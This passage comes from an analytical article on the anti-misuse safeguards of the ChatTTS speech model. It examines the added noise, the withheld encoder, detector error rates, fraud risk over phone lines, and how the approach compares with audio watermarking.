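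Deliberate degradation made bad audio harder to diagnose, a drawback 2noise didn't mention. A bad clip could come from the added noise, a bug or the model's general instability, and users had no clean version to compare it with. In its FAQ, 2noise attributes poor audio quality to the model's autoregressive design, although it admits earlier on the same page that it made the audio worse on purpose.

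### Would a fraud victim hear it?

The noise in ChatTTS's public version would probably not hinder misuse on a traditional phone call. Such a call carries roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, which is enough to understand speech, and any noise above that band would be lost before it reached the victim. 2noise never published the noise's frequency, but it probably lies above 3,400 hertz, because 2noise calls it "high-frequency" and the model produces sound up to 12,000 hertz.

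The MP3 damage could be more noticeable over the phone, since heavy compression also affects the frequencies a phone carries. But phone networks compress speech too, and people are used to bad lines, so a slightly dull voice would be unlikely to make anyone suspicious. A caller could even use the poor sound as an excuse for not sounding quite right.

Many newer mobile calls carry sound up to about 7,000 hertz, and internet calling apps can carry more, so some of the noise might reach a listener. But the hiss would only warn someone who knows that it might mean synthetic speech, and 2noise's statement doesn't explain what to listen for.

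ChatTTS's unintended faults were more likely to expose a scam caller than its deliberate safeguards were. A caller would find it hard to explain a stray word, a sudden second voice, or a silence of several seconds before every answer. 2noise reduced that delay by adding streaming in version 0.1.1, which made ChatTTS more practical for scam calls as well as for honest chatbots.

### How long the restraints lasted

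The encoder became public on 18 July 2024. The contributor fumiama proposed adding it to the model's Hugging Face page in *feat: add DVAE with encoder* (2024), and 2noise's account accepted the change the same day.

Version 0.2.0 added the code to work with the new encoder and made fine-tuning easier. 2noise announced "ZeroShot support" in one line of the change notes and set no condition there on whose voice people could copy. In the same period, the contributors added a check for tampered model files and stopped using a file format that could hide malicious code, but these security changes protect people who run ChatTTS, not the people whose voices they might imitate.

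It isn't clear how well ChatTTS clones a voice. Du and colleagues scored how closely several models matched a speaker, where 1 is a perfect match. CosyVoice scored 0.743, GPT-SoVITS 0.405 and OpenVoice 0.299. Du and colleagues left ChatTTS's entry blank, although their paper came out five months after the encoder.

Voice cloning was already possible with other free software when ChatTTS appeared. One early project added cloning to ChatTTS by combining it with OpenVoice, which dates from 2023. Withholding the encoder therefore made cloning less convenient without preventing it.

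The noise lasted longer because 2noise never replaced the public weights with a clean version. But ordinary speech enhancement, which cleans up poor recordings, can reduce such noise.

### Did 2noise ever release its detector?

There is no sign that 2noise has released the detector it promised. The change notes for versions up to 0.2.4 don't mention one. The project description that accompanied version 0.2.5 in April 2026, nearly two years after the promise, still lists the release as planned.

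Other researchers have since tested their own detectors on ChatTTS. Wang and colleagues generated about 3 million clips with 11 text-to-speech systems, including ChatTTS, and 10 vocoders. They paired each real recording with synthetic versions of the same words, then ran nine existing detectors on them.

The reported metric is the equal error rate (EER). A detector gives each clip a score, and clips that score below a chosen threshold count as fake. Raising the threshold flags more real recordings as fake, while lowering it lets more fakes through. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real recordings flagged equals the share of fakes missed. An EER of zero is perfect, 50% is no better than chance, and anything higher means the detector is wrong more often than right.

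These are the results for six of the detectors. The real speech came from volunteers reading short texts in one test and from recordings of the US Congress in the other.

| Detector | ChatTTS, volunteers | All TTS voices, volunteers | ChatTTS, Congress | All TTS voices, Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLR+R+A | 8.3% | 28.8% | 38.0% | 54.4% |
| XLR+SLS | 10.1% | 31.2% | 36.3% | 54.5% |
| NVA | 45.0% | 64.5% | 40.1% | 62.2% |
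| RawNet2 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 52.1% | 39.2% |
| AASIST | 63.3% | 55.6% | 70.9% | 58.2% |
| PC-Dart | 64.0% | 50.4% | 23.7% | 5.8% |

The first two detectors, which build on a large pretrained speech model, were much better at detecting speech from ChatTTS than speech from the average system. The deliberate noise doesn't seem to be the reason, since both did better still on YourTTS, an older model with no known deliberate flaw. Even these detectors were wrong more than a third of the time when the real speech came from Congress.

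The detectors RawNet2, AASIST and PC-Dart did worse on ChatTTS than on the average system. This is some evidence that the noise did not reliably mark speech as synthetic, though nobody had trained these detectors to look for it.

### Could the flaw have made detection harder?

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues raises this possibility. They trained five detectors, each on the volunteers' recordings and the output of a different TTS system, none of them ChatTTS. The detectors had average error rates of 10% to 18% across all the TTS voices, but 36% to 59% on ChatTTS.

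The real recordings may explain some of this. They came from Common Voice, which volunteers record and Mozilla distributes as MP3 files. A detector trained on compressed real speech and uncompressed synthetic speech could learn to treat compression as a sign of real speech. 2noise compressed ChatTTS's training audio with MP3, so the model's clips might pass as real.

Wang and colleagues also trained five detectors on copies of the real recordings that they had run through a vocoder. Those copies keep many of the originals' flaws, so compression is a less useful clue. For three of the detectors, ChatTTS was the easiest TTS voice to detect, with error rates of 4% to 16%. One of the three was trained on copies from Vocos, the vocoder ChatTTS uses, and may only have been detecting traces of Vocos.

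This explanation remains a guess. The other two vocoder-trained detectors had error rates of 32% and 54% on ChatTTS. The detectors trained on a single TTS system also missed some OpenVoice voices, and there is no reason to think OpenVoice has the same flaw. Wang and colleagues didn't test what the noise or the compression contributed.

Detectors became much more accurate when trained on speech from many systems, including ChatTTS. The two strongest detectors then had average error rates below 1% on the AUDETER collection. For ChatTTS, this training required only samples of its output, which anyone with the public model can generate. Simulating a phone line raised the error rate of the XLR+SLS detector by 7.3 points without this training and by 3.8 points with it.

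Huang and colleagues also included ChatTTS among the 40 generators in their collection. A detector they trained on speech from another Chinese model, FireRedTTS, did well on ChatTTS, although detectors trained on one system often failed on others. They converted every clip to 16,000 measurements per second, which removes all sound above 8,000 hertz. If the noise 2noise added lies above that limit, the detector must have recognised ChatTTS by something else.

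### Has anyone used ChatTTS for a crime?

Neither 2noise nor the two detection teams cite a crime committed with ChatTTS. 2noise mentions only potential criminal use. Huang and colleagues cite a real fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice, but it happened in 2019, five years before ChatTTS existed.

An absence of reported fraud involving ChatTTS is weak evidence that the safeguards worked. Victims rarely learn which program produced a voice, and 2noise gave investigators no watermark or detector for identifying ChatTTS audio. Fraudsters may have avoided ChatTTS because of the noise, preferred a tool that could clone voices from the start, or used ChatTTS without anyone finding out.

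### The case for 2noise's approach

The best argument for the safeguards is that they interfere little with legitimate use. A researcher studying pauses or laughter can work with slightly noisy audio, and the loss of quality appears small in the automatic scores. Many people who might misuse a tool are not experts, so a safeguard can be worth having even if experts can get around it. Someone who wanted to imitate a classmate for a prank, for example, would have found no cloning function at launch and might have given up.

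This argument is strongest for the first seven weeks, when the encoder was missing. It is weaker for the noise, which didn't stop a casual user from typing a script, picking a random voice and playing the result down a phone line.

The safeguards' effect also depends on there being no easier tool, and by 2026 there were several. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an open model that clones a voice from three seconds of audio. The team trained it on more than 5 million hours of speech, 125 times as much as the public ChatTTS, and released it under a licence that permits commercial use. Willison cloned his own voice with it using a free demonstration in his browser, and warned that voice cloning was now available to anyone with a web browser.

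Audio quality has also improved. VoxCPM's developers advertise that their model, another open one that clones voices, produces 48,000 audio samples per second, twice ChatTTS's rate. A criminal choosing a tool in 2026 would have little reason to pick ChatTTS, even without the added noise.

### Noise compared with a watermark

Chatterbox, an open model from Resemble AI, takes a different approach by offering voice cloning from about five seconds of audio and putting a watermark called PerTh in every clip, according to the company's *Chatterbox Turbo*. Resemble AI says the watermark survives MP3 compression and editing.

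A watermark is much better than hiss for detecting synthetic speech. A video site that found PerTh in an upload would have strong evidence that the clip came from Chatterbox, whereas hiss could come from any cheap microphone. The watermark also lets honest users keep the full sound quality. In *Chatterbox Multilingual v3 TTS with Embedded Watermarking for 25 Languages*, Resemble AI presents the watermark partly as preparation for Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can read. The noise in ChatTTS would probably not meet this requirement, because 2noise has published no way to recognise it.

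The noise is harder to remove than a watermark like Chatterbox's because it is part of the weights. Chatterbox adds its watermark by default, even when people run the model on their own computers, but Resemble AI's *Resemble Voice Creation* gives the licence as MIT, which allows them to remove the watermarking step from the code.

A watermark also doesn't protect a person who answers the phone unless the phone company or an app checks the call for it. It is most useful on sites that look for it, and against people who don't know it is there or don't bother to remove it.
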